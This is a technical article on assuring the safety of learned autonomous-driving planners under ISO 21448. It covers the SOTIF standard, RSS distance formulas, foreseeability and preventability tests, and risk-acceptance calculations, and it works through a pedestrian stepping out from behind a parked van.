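# Safety assurance for learned autonomous driving planners under scenario-based validation

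## What a learned planner is and what the SOTIF standard asks of it

A motion planner is the part of an automated vehicle that decides where the vehicle goes over the next few seconds. A learned planner makes that decision with a neural network trained on data instead of rules written by engineers. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that others can check, that a vehicle with such a planner is safe enough for public roads. Much of the evidence comes from scenario-based validation, in which engineers describe traffic situations, put the planner through them in simulation, on a test track or on the road, and record what the vehicle does.

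The standard for this work is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), which engineers shorten to SOTIF. It covers dangers that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken.

### The planner's place in the vehicle

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how automated vehicles have long relied on a chain of separately built parts. Perception turns data from cameras and lidar (laser distance sensors) into a list of objects and a map of the road. Prediction estimates where the objects will move. The planner then chooses a trajectory, and a controller converts it into steering, throttle and braking. An error in one part passes to the next, so a pedestrian in the wrong place in the object list leads to a wrong prediction and then a wrong plan.

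The planner usually outputs a list of waypoints, each giving the position the vehicle should reach at a set time. Some planners output speed and curvature profiles instead, and a few skip the trajectory and output steering, throttle and brake values directly. This choice affects safety work because an engineer or a monitoring program can check a whole trajectory before the vehicle follows it, while a single brake value leaves little to check.

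### Three forms of learned planner

An object-level planner replaces one link in the chain: it takes the object list as input and returns a trajectory. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes a current example for CARLA, the driving simulator that academic groups use most. PlanT 2.0 is a transformer, a type of network that computes, for each element of its input, how much information to mix in from every other element. Its input has one entry for each vehicle, pedestrian, static object, stop sign and traffic light up to 100 metres ahead, plus a small top-down image of the roads. It returns equally spaced path points, which determine the steering, and timed waypoints, which determine the speed. According to *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026), which examines the same planner, the planned speed depends only on the third and fourth waypoints, so the positions of these two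 points determine whether the vehicle brakes for a pedestrian.

PlanT 2.0 gets the true position of every object from the simulator, so its object list misses no pedestrians and includes no phantom cars. In a real vehicle, the list would come from perception and contain such errors, and tests of the planner alone would leave them out.

An end-to-end planner takes sensor data directly, and its developers train perception and planning as one network. Well-known examples from Hu and colleagues' survey are UniAD, VAD and DiffusionDrive. Some designs include object detection or mapping as an extra training task, and others go straight from image to trajectory. Developers don't have to decide in advance what belongs in an object list, so a pair of feet visible under a parked van can in principle affect the plan. However, an investigator cannot easily find out why a plan was bad. Gerstenecker and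 colleagues chose an object list for this reason. They can move or delete a car by editing one entry, whereas changing camera images in a controlled way is laborious, and a failure in an end-to-end system may have started in perception or in planning.

Vision-language-action (VLA) models add language. Hu and colleagues write the general design as a = H(F(x)). The input x contains images, instructions in words and the vehicle's own state. F is a large vision-language model that combines these inputs, and H is an output stage that turns the result into an action a. H may produce the trajectory as text, compute it as numbers, select it from a set of candidates or generate it step by step from noise. The model can also output a written description of the scene or a reason for its plan alongside the trajectory. In a single-system design, one model does all of this. In a dual-system design such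 as DriveVLM, the vision-language model guides a separate, faster planner, which computes the trajectory and can enforce physical limits on it.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, treat VLA models as the latest stage of development, after modular chains and end-to-end planners, and cite NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 of 2025 among the systems. *Language2Drive* (2026), which tests whether VLA models follow instructions, cites DriveMA, Qwen-Drive-1.0 and OpenDriveVLA from 2026. A model can write a plausible reason that did not determine its trajectory, and only a test can show whether it did, so Hu and colleagues are too quick to count the written reasons as a gain in interpretability.

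### Imitation learning and reinforcement learning

Imitation learning trains a planner to copy an expert driver. The training set pairs recorded scenes with what the expert did in each, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights until its trajectories are as close as possible, on average, to the expert's. For PlanT 2.0, the set holds about 500,000 samples, and the expert is a program, PDM-Lite, which follows hand-written rules and has access to the simulator's true object positions. The method is simple, and developers can supply examples of good driving instead of defining it. Hu and colleagues name two weaknesses. One is distribution shift, which arises because the examples cover situations the expert encountered, and a small error by the planner can lead to others. The other is causal confusion, in which the planner relies on a cue that accompanies the right action in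 the data but is not the reason for it.

Reinforcement learning trains the planner with a score instead of examples. The planner drives in a simulator and receives rewards (for progress, say) and penalties (for collisions), and training shifts its weights towards actions that scored higher. Think2Drive and CaRL are planners of this kind for CARLA. In a variant called self-play, copies of one planner share the road and train by interacting with each other. *SPACeR* (2025) cites GIGAFlow as the representative work, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies the approach to end-to-end planners. Reinforcement learning needs a great many trials, a good reward function is hard to write, and behaviour learned in a simulator may not carry over to real streets. *SPACeR* describes another problem, which matters for pedestrians: a planner that only maximises reward can drift away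 from human driving habits, so people cannot anticipate what it will do. *SPACeR* addresses this by taking part of the reward from a large model of human driving.

The benchmark results do not establish which method drives better. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, Gerstenecker and colleagues report a driving score of 92.4 for PlanT 2.0, with a standard deviation of 1.7 across training runs, and 91.85 for Think2Drive. On the longer routes of Longest6 v2, PlanT 2.0 scored 74.7 and CaRL scored 64. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, so it mixes progress with safety and is a poor measure of the risk to any one pedestrian.

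### Why a planner with no fault can still be dangerous

Despite that high score, PlanT 2.0 still failed about one in six of the Bench2Drive routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues investigated such failures by altering a roadworks scene. When they moved the obstacle into the opposite lane or to the right of the vehicle's lane, the planner still swerved as though the obstacle were in its own lane. When they removed the traffic cones but left the main warning sign, the planner did not react at all. They attributed this to the training data, because obstacles in the simulator vary so little that a fixed swerve whenever cones appeared was enough to reproduce what the expert did.

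Nothing had malfunctioned. The computer worked, the object list was accurate, and the network correctly computed its output from its weights. The experiment used a simulator with few kinds of obstacle, so it shows the type of danger but not how often it occurs on real roads.

ISO 26262, the series on functional safety, addresses malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. These include random hardware failures and mistakes in hardware or software design that make the system deviate from its intended functionality. The series assumes that the intended functionality is itself safe, so it does not cover hazards that arise when the system works as intended. ISO wrote ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, to address those hazards, and its introduction names machine learning as especially affected. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarizes what ISO 21448 adds as coverage of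 incomplete requirements and technical limitations.

ISO 26262 and the SOTIF standard overlap somewhat. ISO concedes that an insufficiency could be interpreted as a systematic fault, but justifies a separate standard because insufficiencies require different measures. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an analysis of SOTIF for AI-based driving, also places component insufficiencies under both standards, but finds that ISO 26262 does not adequately cover those in AI components.

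ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the newest of the three and adapts the two earlier standards to AI elements. It provides a causal model of a network's insufficiencies, a method for deriving safety requirements on the network, and guidance on data sets, testing and operation. The other two standards still cover hazard and risk analysis, which concerns the vehicle as a whole. ISO did not set detailed requirements for the process or the product because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes fast, so the developer has to build a separate assurance argument for each project.

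If a learned planner responds badly when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on a city street, the cause determines which standard applies. ISO 26262 covers a memory error that corrupts the trajectory. ISO 21448 covers late braking that happens without any malfunction because the training data held few such pedestrians, and ISO/PAS 8800 guides the work on the data and the network. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, covers an attacker tampering with the camera.

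These standards are voluntary, and legal duties come from other sources, such as the 2026 UN regulation on automated driving. ISO is also preparing a new edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. Its project entry shows a working draft under study since 3 July 2026, and the 2022 edition remains current until that work is complete.

### From triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 is built around a cause-and-effect model that starts with a triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a reaction of the system. The triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, which is either an insufficiency of specification (a gap in the requirements) or a performance insufficiency (a limit of the technology). If the insufficiency is in one element of the system, such as the planner, that element produces a deficient output, which ISO calls an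 output insufficiency. An output insufficiency, alone or together with those of other elements, leads to hazardous behaviour, a term that always refers to the whole vehicle. Hazardous behaviour causes a hazard, a potential source of harm. A hazardous event occurs when the hazard occurs in a scenario where it can hurt someone. Harm follows if nobody gains sufficient control of the event.

ISO illustrates the first half with automated emergency braking on a highway. The system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard for some seconds. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, perhaps the sign's position on a bend. The performance insufficiency is the low accuracy of perception, or a misclassification by the algorithm. The hazardous behaviour is the braking, which is hazardous even on an empty road where it hurts nobody. Harm also requires something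 else, such as a car close behind whose driver cannot stop in time.

In the van example, the triggering condition is that the pedestrian becomes visible late, at the edge of the van. The planner's performance insufficiency is that it keeps planning at nearly the old speed for too long after the pedestrian enters its input. The resulting trajectory is the output insufficiency. The vehicle follows it and does not brake enough, which is the hazardous behaviour. With the pedestrian in the vehicle's path, this becomes a hazardous event, and harm follows unless a driver (if there is one) or a separate emergency brake intervenes, or the pedestrian steps back.

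An insufficiency in the specification can also cause the same collision. Perhaps nobody specified that the vehicle should slow down beside objects that hide the pavement, so the planner met its specification in full. This distinction matters because more training data will not repair a missing requirement.

A triggering condition is also seldom a single factor. When a detector misses an object, *STEAM & MoSAFE* treats the triggering condition as the object together with whatever else contributed to the miss, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. For example, a pedestrian in dark clothes behind a van may be a triggering condition at dusk but not at noon.

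Functional insufficiencies are harder to locate in end-to-end planners. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), which applies the model to a conventional planner, locates an insufficiency either in the whole system or in one of its "Sense", "Plan" and "Act" parts. A network that goes from camera image to trajectory has no boundary between sensing and planning. When it brakes late for the pedestrian, an analyst can describe the late braking with certainty but needs further experiments to tell whether the network failed to register the pedestrian or did register the pedestrian but planned badly.

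*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that the standard's definitions are circular. The standard describes hazardous behaviour as the result of insufficiencies activated by triggering conditions, but its definitions of both those terms already rely on hazardous behaviour. A developer therefore has to define, in measurable terms and before the analysis starts, which vehicle behaviour counts as hazardous.

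### Scenes, scenarios and the four areas

A scene is a snapshot of the road, the surroundings and everyone in them at one moment. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, with the actions and events that link them. For example, a van parked at the kerb with a pedestrian hidden behind it is a scene. It becomes part of a scenario when the automated vehicle approaches, the pedestrian steps out and the vehicle brakes. The description "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van" doesn't specify the speeds, distances or lighting. A concrete scenario specifies every such parameter, and a simulator can only run concrete scenarios.

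The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which the developer has specified that the driving system should work. These can include place, time, weather and properties of the vehicle, such as its speed. A driver who switches the system on outside the ODD misuses it. ISO treats such misuse, when reasonably foreseeable, as a potential triggering condition, even if the software could have been designed to prevent it.

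ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios in the ODD into four areas, according to whether a scenario leads to hazardous behaviour and whether anyone has identified it. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) list the four areas by number in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

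The pedestrian behind the van is an area 2 scenario if the developers have tested it and seen the vehicle brake late. A person backing out from behind the van while pulling a trolley is an area 3 scenario if the vehicle would also brake late for them and nobody has thought of that case.

Engineers aim to shrink areas 2 and 3. They reduce area 2 by correcting the planner or by restricting where and how it drives. They reduce area 3 by searching for unknown hazardous scenarios, and each one they find moves into area 2, where they can deal with it. The standard's "ultimate goal", as quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), is an argument that the residual risk from hazardous scenarios is "sufficiently low". The standard does not require either area to be empty.

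That is hard to argue for area 3, because nobody can count scenarios that have not been identified. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but provides no metric for the number of hazardous scenarios or for how often they occur. A learned planner adds another difficulty, because the sorting of scenarios into areas holds only for one trained version of the network. After retraining, a scenario from area 1 may be hazardous.

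### The activities in order

ISO arranges the work in nine clauses, numbered 5 to 13. A developer has to:

5. Specify the function and design the system, with known performance limits in mind.
6. Identify the hazards, evaluate their risk, and set acceptance criteria, which represent the absence of unreasonable risk.
7. Look for potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, with separate attention to planning algorithms, to sensors and actuators, and to misuse, and judge whether the system's response is acceptable.
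8. Modify the function where the risk is too high, by changing the system, restricting the function (a lower speed beside parked vehicles, for instance), handing authority over to a driver or countering misuse.
9. Define a strategy for verification and validation, including the tests that will supply the evidence.
10. Evaluate the known scenarios, testing sensing, planning and actuation separately and then the integrated system.
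11. Evaluate the unknown scenarios and the residual risk that they carry.
12. Judge whether the evidence as a whole achieves the SOTIF and give a recommendation on release, for which developers commonly assemble a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated environment.
13. Monitor the vehicles in the field, and evaluate and resolve the problems that appear there.

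In the superseded draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the titles of clauses 10 and 11 tied them to areas 2 and 3 respectively. The published titles refer to known and unknown scenarios but omit the word "hazardous". The wider wording suits practice better, because testers often learn whether a scenario is hazardous only by running the test.

Every modification made under clause 8 feeds back into the specification in clause 5, so the clauses form a loop. If the developers retrain the planner because it braked late for the pedestrian, they have to re-examine its hazards and triggering conditions, and the earlier test results no longer describe the network that will be in the car.

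## Defining hazardous planning behaviour and acceptable risk

Before anyone can test a planner, the developer has to state what the planner must not do. With a rule-based planner, engineers can start from the program, which already includes limits such as a minimum gap to the car ahead. A learned planner has no such explicit limits, because its driving policy, which ISO defines as the strategy and rules for acceptable actions of the vehicle, exists only as network weights. The training data record what expert drivers did, but not which of those actions were necessary for safety. For example, a driver who slowed beside a parked van may have been cautious or may have been slowing for a red light. The developer therefore has to write the limits separately, in quantities that a tester can measure from outside, such as speed, distance and time.

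*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Lina Putze and colleagues, avoids the circular definitions in ISO 21448 by defining hazardous behaviour as "behavior of the functionality which can lead to a hazard", which includes failing to act. In their example, an automated car that keeps the usual distance behind a truck with plates of ice on its roof is already behaving hazardously, even if the ice never falls. They also advise against treating the collision itself as the hazard, because the analysis should find the points at which measures such as emergency braking could still help.

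In the parked-van scenario, the hazardous behaviour is better defined as "the vehicle does not slow down enough to stop for a pedestrian who emerges from behind a parked van" than as "the vehicle hits the pedestrian", because the collision comes too late in the sequence of events to be a useful definition. The better definition covers both reacting too late and approaching too fast, although "enough" still has to be quantified.

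### Traffic rules in formal logic

Traffic law is the obvious place to start. Engineers can translate a rule into temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time, and have a program check any recorded or simulated drive against it. The speed limit becomes

G (v ≤ v_limit)

where v is the vehicle's speed and G means "at every moment of the drive". A red light needs a second operator, "until": the vehicle stays behind the line until the light turns green. Some versions of the logic also give the margin by which the vehicle kept or broke the rule. For rules like these, the program needs only the trajectory and a description of the surroundings, so it doesn't matter what kind of network produced the plan.

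Legislators did not write traffic law for machines to check. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that traffic laws are well defined except for the duty of care, the general obligation to act with reasonable care towards others. Rules also have exceptions. A driver may have to cross a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry, which a literal formula would count as a violation. Engineers can deal with such conflicts by ranking the rules, so that a more important rule overrides a less important one.

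The duty of care is harder to deal with. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, a car that passes the van at 40 km/h satisfies the speed rule and may still be unable to stop for the pedestrian. An extra formula could cap the speed beside parked vehicles, but the value of that cap has to come from a model of braking and of what other people might do.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the automotive technology company Mobileye developed responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care. They aim for a car that never causes an accident, not one that is never in an accident, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from steering into it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the model, describes RSS as less about how to drive safely than about breaking safety down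 into checkable conditions.

The best-known condition is the safe longitudinal distance between a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes at up to b_max. The rear car needs a response time ρ, during which it may even be accelerating at up to a_max, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision is

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v_r + a_max·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max))

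The first two terms inside the bracket sum to the distance the rear car covers during its response time. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If both cars drive at 40 km/h, with illustrative values of ρ = 0.5 s, a_max = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², d_min is 10.3 m.

When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must make a "proper response" by braking at b_min or harder once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car ahead. A collision can only happen after the gap becomes unsafe, and from that moment the proper response leaves just enough room to stop. A similar formula gives a safe lateral distance, and a situation counts as dangerous only if both the longitudinal and lateral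 distances are too short.

The guarantee depends on its parameter values, and the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. A developer could assume that the front car can stop instantly, but then d_min in the example rises from 10.3 m to 18.0 m, and normal traffic could not flow. For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as setting a culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness. That seems right, and it means mathematics cannot determine how cautious a planner should be.

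According to *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024), the proof also requires all traffic participants, not just the automated vehicle, to meet certain constraints. A pedestrian who steps out without looking may not meet them. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), a recent application of the model, still defines both distances in coordinates that follow the lane, which suits cars better than people crossing it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that their approach extends to pedestrians and hidden areas, and one of their five basic rules is to be careful where visibility is limited. But the distance formula above starts from an object's known position, which is missing for a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

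RSS can be applied to a learned planner even if nobody can prove anything useful about the planner's neural network. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that RSS treats each vehicle as a black box and imposes a contract on its behaviour, so the proof concerns the contract and not the network. A tester can therefore count how often a learned planner breaks the contract without understanding why. A separate program can also monitor the contract while the vehicle drives and hand control to a simpler controller when the planner breaks it.

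### The careful and competent driver

Regulators instead compare the system with a good human driver. UN Regulation 157, which the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved in 2021, covers automated lane keeping systems. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes the regulation as applying to motorway driving below 60 km/h without lane changes. The regulation sets a minimum following distance for each speed and, for cars that cut in, a threshold on the time to collision (the distance to the other car divided by the closing speed). It also forbids the system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it bases preventability on the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver. ISO 34502, a standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, similarly uses a competent and careful human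 driver as the benchmark. Regulation 157 does not cover planners for urban driving, but their developers can apply the same principle.

Both adjectives need numbers. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, propose a way to calculate each of them. For foreseeability they choose a threshold ε, in events per hour, and look for a range of scenario parameters that satisfies

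E[n] · (1 − P(parameters within the range)) = ε

where E[n] is the expected number of scenarios of that type per hour of driving. Everything inside the range counts as foreseeable. They applied this to 63 hours of driving by 20 experienced drivers, in which a leading vehicle slowed down 1,300 times, or 20.6 times per hour. With ε = 0.1 per hour, the range has to contain 99.51% of such cases, and one such range reaches up to an average deceleration of 3.01 m/s². With ε = 0.01 it reaches 5.41 m/s².

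They tried a second statistical method, which uses only the most extreme 10% of the data and bounds only the deceleration, and got limits of 2.34 and 3.36 m/s². At the stricter threshold, whether a leading car braking at 4 m/s² is "reasonably foreseeable" therefore depends on which method the analyst chooses. Part of the problem is that 0.01 per hour means once in 100 hours, and the whole data set covers less time than that.

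To assess preventability, de Gelder and Op den Camp put a model of a human driver into the simulated scenario. The driver's reaction time varies randomly, with a mean of 0.92 s and a standard deviation of 0.28 s, and braking cannot exceed 6 m/s². Because the reaction time varies, the same concrete scenario can end in a collision in one run and not in the next. They repeat the run until they are 99% certain whether the chance of a collision is above or below a chosen limit, such as 50%. With a 50% limit, this takes at least seven runs, and they stop at 100.

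The result depends heavily on the driver model. De Gelder and Op den Camp mention a study that compared four driver models, two of which also appear in an amendment to the regulation. They also mention a model used by Waymo, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examined the three scenario types in Regulation 157 and found that the choice of scenario parameters also affects the outcome, by an amount that varies with the driver model and the test criteria. A regulator can make the test repeatable by prescribing one driver model and one set of parameters, but this doesn't ensure that the prescribed model is the right one.

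A more serious problem for the van example is that a purely reactive driver model leaves out much of what makes a human driver careful, such as slowing down before anything has happened. The fuzzy safety model, one of the measures in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, partly addresses this problem because it allows for defensive driving, in which the driver brakes early and gently to avoid braking hard later.

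### The pedestrian behind the van

Take a vehicle that approaches the parked van at 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s. It reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v·t + v² / (2b) = 11.1 × 0.5 + 11.1² / (2 × 6) ≈ 5.6 + 10.3 ≈ 15.8 m

which is also what the RSS formula gives for a stationary obstacle if the vehicle does not accelerate during its response time. If the pedestrian appears 12 m ahead, the vehicle cannot stop in time and reaches the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. Solving the same equation for a distance of 12 m gives a speed of 9.4 m/s, so only a vehicle at or below about 34 km/h can stop.

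Suppose the specification requires the vehicle to brake at 6 m/s² within 0.5 s of detecting a pedestrian. At 40 km/h, the planner can meet this requirement and still hit a pedestrian first detected 12 m ahead. ISO 21448 calls this an insufficiency of specification. Requiring a faster reaction would not solve the problem, because the vehicle would have to react in about 0.15 s to stop in time. If the reaction time stayed at 0.5 s, the vehicle would need to brake at 9.6 m/s², which is near the limit of what tyres can deliver on dry asphalt. The planner therefore has to slow down before it detects anyone.

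The preventability test can miss a planner that drives too fast past a parked van. A human driver with the mean reaction time of 0.92 s and the same brakes needs 20.5 m to stop from 40 km/h, and could stop within 12 m only from about 28 km/h or less. If the simulated scenario begins with both vehicles at 40 km/h and the pedestrian already stepping out, the human driver also hits the pedestrian, so the collision counts as unpreventable and the planner passes. A fair comparison has to start well before the van and use a model of a careful driver who slows down beside parked vehicles. The developer should also not accept the human's 0.92 s as a standard for a machine that can react in 0.5 s.

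The specification needs a second requirement, on approach speed. Where a parked vehicle hides the pavement and a pedestrian could appear 12 m ahead, the planner must drive at 34 km/h or less. This limit depends on the assumed distance. A pedestrian who appears 6 m ahead requires a speed of about 22 km/h, and no speed is safe if one steps out immediately in front of the bumper. A planner that allowed for every possibility would crawl past every parked van and obstruct the street, the sort of overcautious driving that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to rule out. Driving further from the van helps somewhat, because the vehicle's sensors can then detect a pedestrian behind the van sooner.

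The developer needs data on how far ahead of the vehicle pedestrians emerge, and then has to decide which distances are too rare to require stopping. Some pedestrians will step out closer than whatever distance the developer chooses. The overall rate of harm should include the risk to them, even though the requirement excludes them.

### Principles for setting an acceptable rate

The acceptance criterion, which can be qualitative or quantitative, depends on what counts as unreasonable risk. ISO defines this as risk judged unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. A hazardous behaviour needs an acceptance criterion unless all its hazards are harmless or generally controllable. At this stage, ISO 21448 treats severity and controllability as yes-or-no questions and leaves out exposure, meaning how often people are in a position to be hurt. Putze and colleagues consider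 this a possible step backwards from ISO 26262, which grades all three, and object that ISO 21448 gives no reason for the change. Braking too little for a pedestrian is neither harmless nor generally controllable, so the van example needs a criterion either way.

The standard lists several principles that can justify one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the data that each principle requires.

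ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires the developer to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. The developer supports this with a study of which further measures are feasible. MEM ("minimum endogenous mortality") starts from the lowest death rate of any age group in the population and requires that a new technology not noticeably increase it, so the developer needs mortality statistics. GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good") compares the new system with an existing one, and the developer can reuse the acceptance criterion of a comparable, established system. Positive risk balance requires that the system prevent more harm than it causes, so the developer must analyse both.

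These principles can lead to different decisions about the same planner. Suppose it has far fewer rear-end collisions than human drivers but hits slightly more pedestrians beside parked vans. The overall risk balance could well be positive. Under ALARP, the developer would still have to ask why the vehicle does not slow to 34 km/h there, when doing so would add a few seconds per street. ISO 21448 partly guards against such trade-offs. Putze and colleagues report that it also requires that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users, so a good average is not sufficient.

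Experts also disagree on how much safer than a human driver the system should be. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatality per million hours of driving and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. A positive risk balance would require a much smaller improvement.

For a numerical criterion, the annex to ISO 21448 starts from accident statistics and calculates

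B = M / A

where M is the distance that all vehicles in the market drive in a year, A is the number of relevant accidents in that year, and B is the average distance between two of them. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the standard advises taking the upper bound for M and the lower bound for A, which makes B larger and the criterion stricter. The developer can tighten it further with a safety factor above 1.

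Suppose human drivers in the target market drive 50 billion km a year on city streets and seriously injure 10,000 pedestrians there. Then B is 5 million km. With a safety factor of 2, the planner may cause one such injury per 10 million km, so the acceptance criterion A_H is 1e-7 per km. All these figures are invented. In practice, the inputs call for some caution because the statistics include drunk and distracted drivers, may omit unreported injuries, and cover streets and weather outside the planner's ODD.

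The criterion also gives little justification for ignoring scenarios because they are not "foreseeable". At an average speed of 40 km/h, de Gelder and Op den Camp's stricter foreseeability threshold of 0.01 per hour corresponds to 2.5e-4 per km. Scenarios outside the foreseeable range could therefore occur 2,500 times as often as the criterion allows serious injuries. If even one in a thousand of them ended in a serious injury, they would exceed the criterion by themselves.

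### From accepted harm to accepted behaviour

Serious injuries are too rare to count during development, and waiting for them would be unethical anyway. The developer therefore converts the accepted rate of harm into an accepted rate of hazardous behaviour, R_HB, which testers can observe more often. The conversion in ISO 21448, as Betschinske and colleagues give it, is

R_HB = A_H / (P(S|C) · P(C|E) · P(E|HB))

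P(E|HB) is the probability that, when the hazardous behaviour occurs, someone is in a position to be hurt. In the van example, the pedestrian continues into the vehicle's path instead of stopping at the edge of the van. P(C|E), where C stands for a failure of control, is the probability that nobody can then control the situation. In the example, the pedestrian does not jump back and no separate emergency brake prevents the collision. P(S|C) is the probability that the resulting collision is severe enough to count as the harm in question.

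With the illustrative values P(S|C) = 0.4, P(C|E) = 0.5 and P(E|HB) = 0.1, the product is 0.02, and

R_HB = 1e-7 / 0.02 = 5e-6 per km

An acceptable planner brakes too little for an emerging pedestrian at most once per 200,000 km on average. Only one such failure in 50 leads to a serious injury, so this limit is 50 times the accepted rate of serious injury. The number of kilometres or trials needed to show that a planner meets the limit is a separate statistical question.

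The accepted rate depends a good deal on how the developer defines the hazardous behaviour. If the definition included every occasion on which the vehicle passed a van too fast, with or without a pedestrian, P(E|HB) would be far smaller and the accepted rate far higher. Either definition can work, as long as testers count exactly the behaviour that the probabilities describe.

Putze and colleagues object that the formula's notation assumes each step depends only on the one before it, whereas the severity of a collision, for instance, can also depend on which behaviour led to it. They also object that the formula links one behaviour to one harm. If the planner can injure pedestrians in another way, such as by swerving onto the pavement, both behaviours must share the 1e-7 per km, and the 5e-6 above is too high.

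Their most important objection is that the standard's example treats the probabilities as known from field data, although they can depend on the system itself. Even exposure can depend on decisions such as route planning. A planner that prefers side streets full of parked vans will meet more emerging pedestrians than one that keeps to main roads. The other probabilities can also change with the planner. If a new version approaches vans faster, collisions become more severe. If that raises P(S|C) from 0.4 to 0.8, R_HB falls to 2.5e-6 per km, and a planner tested against the old value could pass with twice the accepted rate of injury.

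Improving a planner can also increase the share of its remaining failures that end in injury. A planner that has learned to handle the easy cases will fail mainly in the hard ones, where the pedestrian is close and has no time to step back.

Putze and colleagues propose to add up the risk over every known combination of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E that can lead to the harm H:

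P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B|T) · P(E|B,T) · P(H|E,B,T)

This corrects the notation and adds the missing sum, but the probabilities still depend on the system, and each needs its own evidence or a justification for omitting it. Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, suggests that traffic data can supply the exposure, P(E|B,T), while test tracks and simulation are better suited to estimating P(B|T), the probability that the planner misbehaves once the triggering condition is present.

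## Finding the conditions that trigger planning failures

Under Clause 7 of ISO 21448, the developer looks for potential functional insufficiencies and the conditions that activate them. For sensors, engineers can start from physics to predict that low sun will dazzle a camera and that fog will scatter a lidar's light. They have no such starting point for a learned planner, because the condition that triggers a failure may look ordinary to a human driver.

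Wan (2025) writes in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* that no mature method exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically. Developers therefore combine several partial methods, and it helps if they first know which weaknesses they are looking for.

### Weaknesses that a scenario can activate

Patel and colleagues distinguish two ways a learned component can fail. It may react unpredictably to new events, or behave inconsistently when its inputs are similar. Rare behaviour by other road users triggers the first kind of failure. In *Approach for Deriving Scenarios for Safety of the Intended Functionality*, Rau, Becker and Brewer list 200 variables for building scenarios, 50 of which are "threats", or departures from normal driving, such as a pedestrian darting into the road. Many of the variables come from the US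 database of fatal crashes, so the list favours factors in fatal crashes involving human drivers. It is unlikely to include someone carrying a large mirror across the street, though a learned planner might never have encountered anything similar.

A planner that handles individual road users well can still fail when several of them interact. For example, a pedestrian might step out from behind a van while a cyclist is overtaking and an oncoming car blocks the other lane. Rau and colleagues' 200 variables form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. Many of these combinations make no sense, but the rest are still too many to write out by hand, which is one reason to automate the search for scenarios.

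Conflicting rules are a third source of planning failures. When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the planner has to ignore a signal it should almost always obey. An imitation planner has no explicit ranking of the rules and can learn which one takes priority only from the few recordings in which an expert faced the same conflict.

Map and route errors give a planner wrong information about where to go. If an old map shows a traffic lane where the city has since put parking spaces, the route leads towards parked vans. The planner may follow the route, follow the road it perceives, or switch back and forth between the two.

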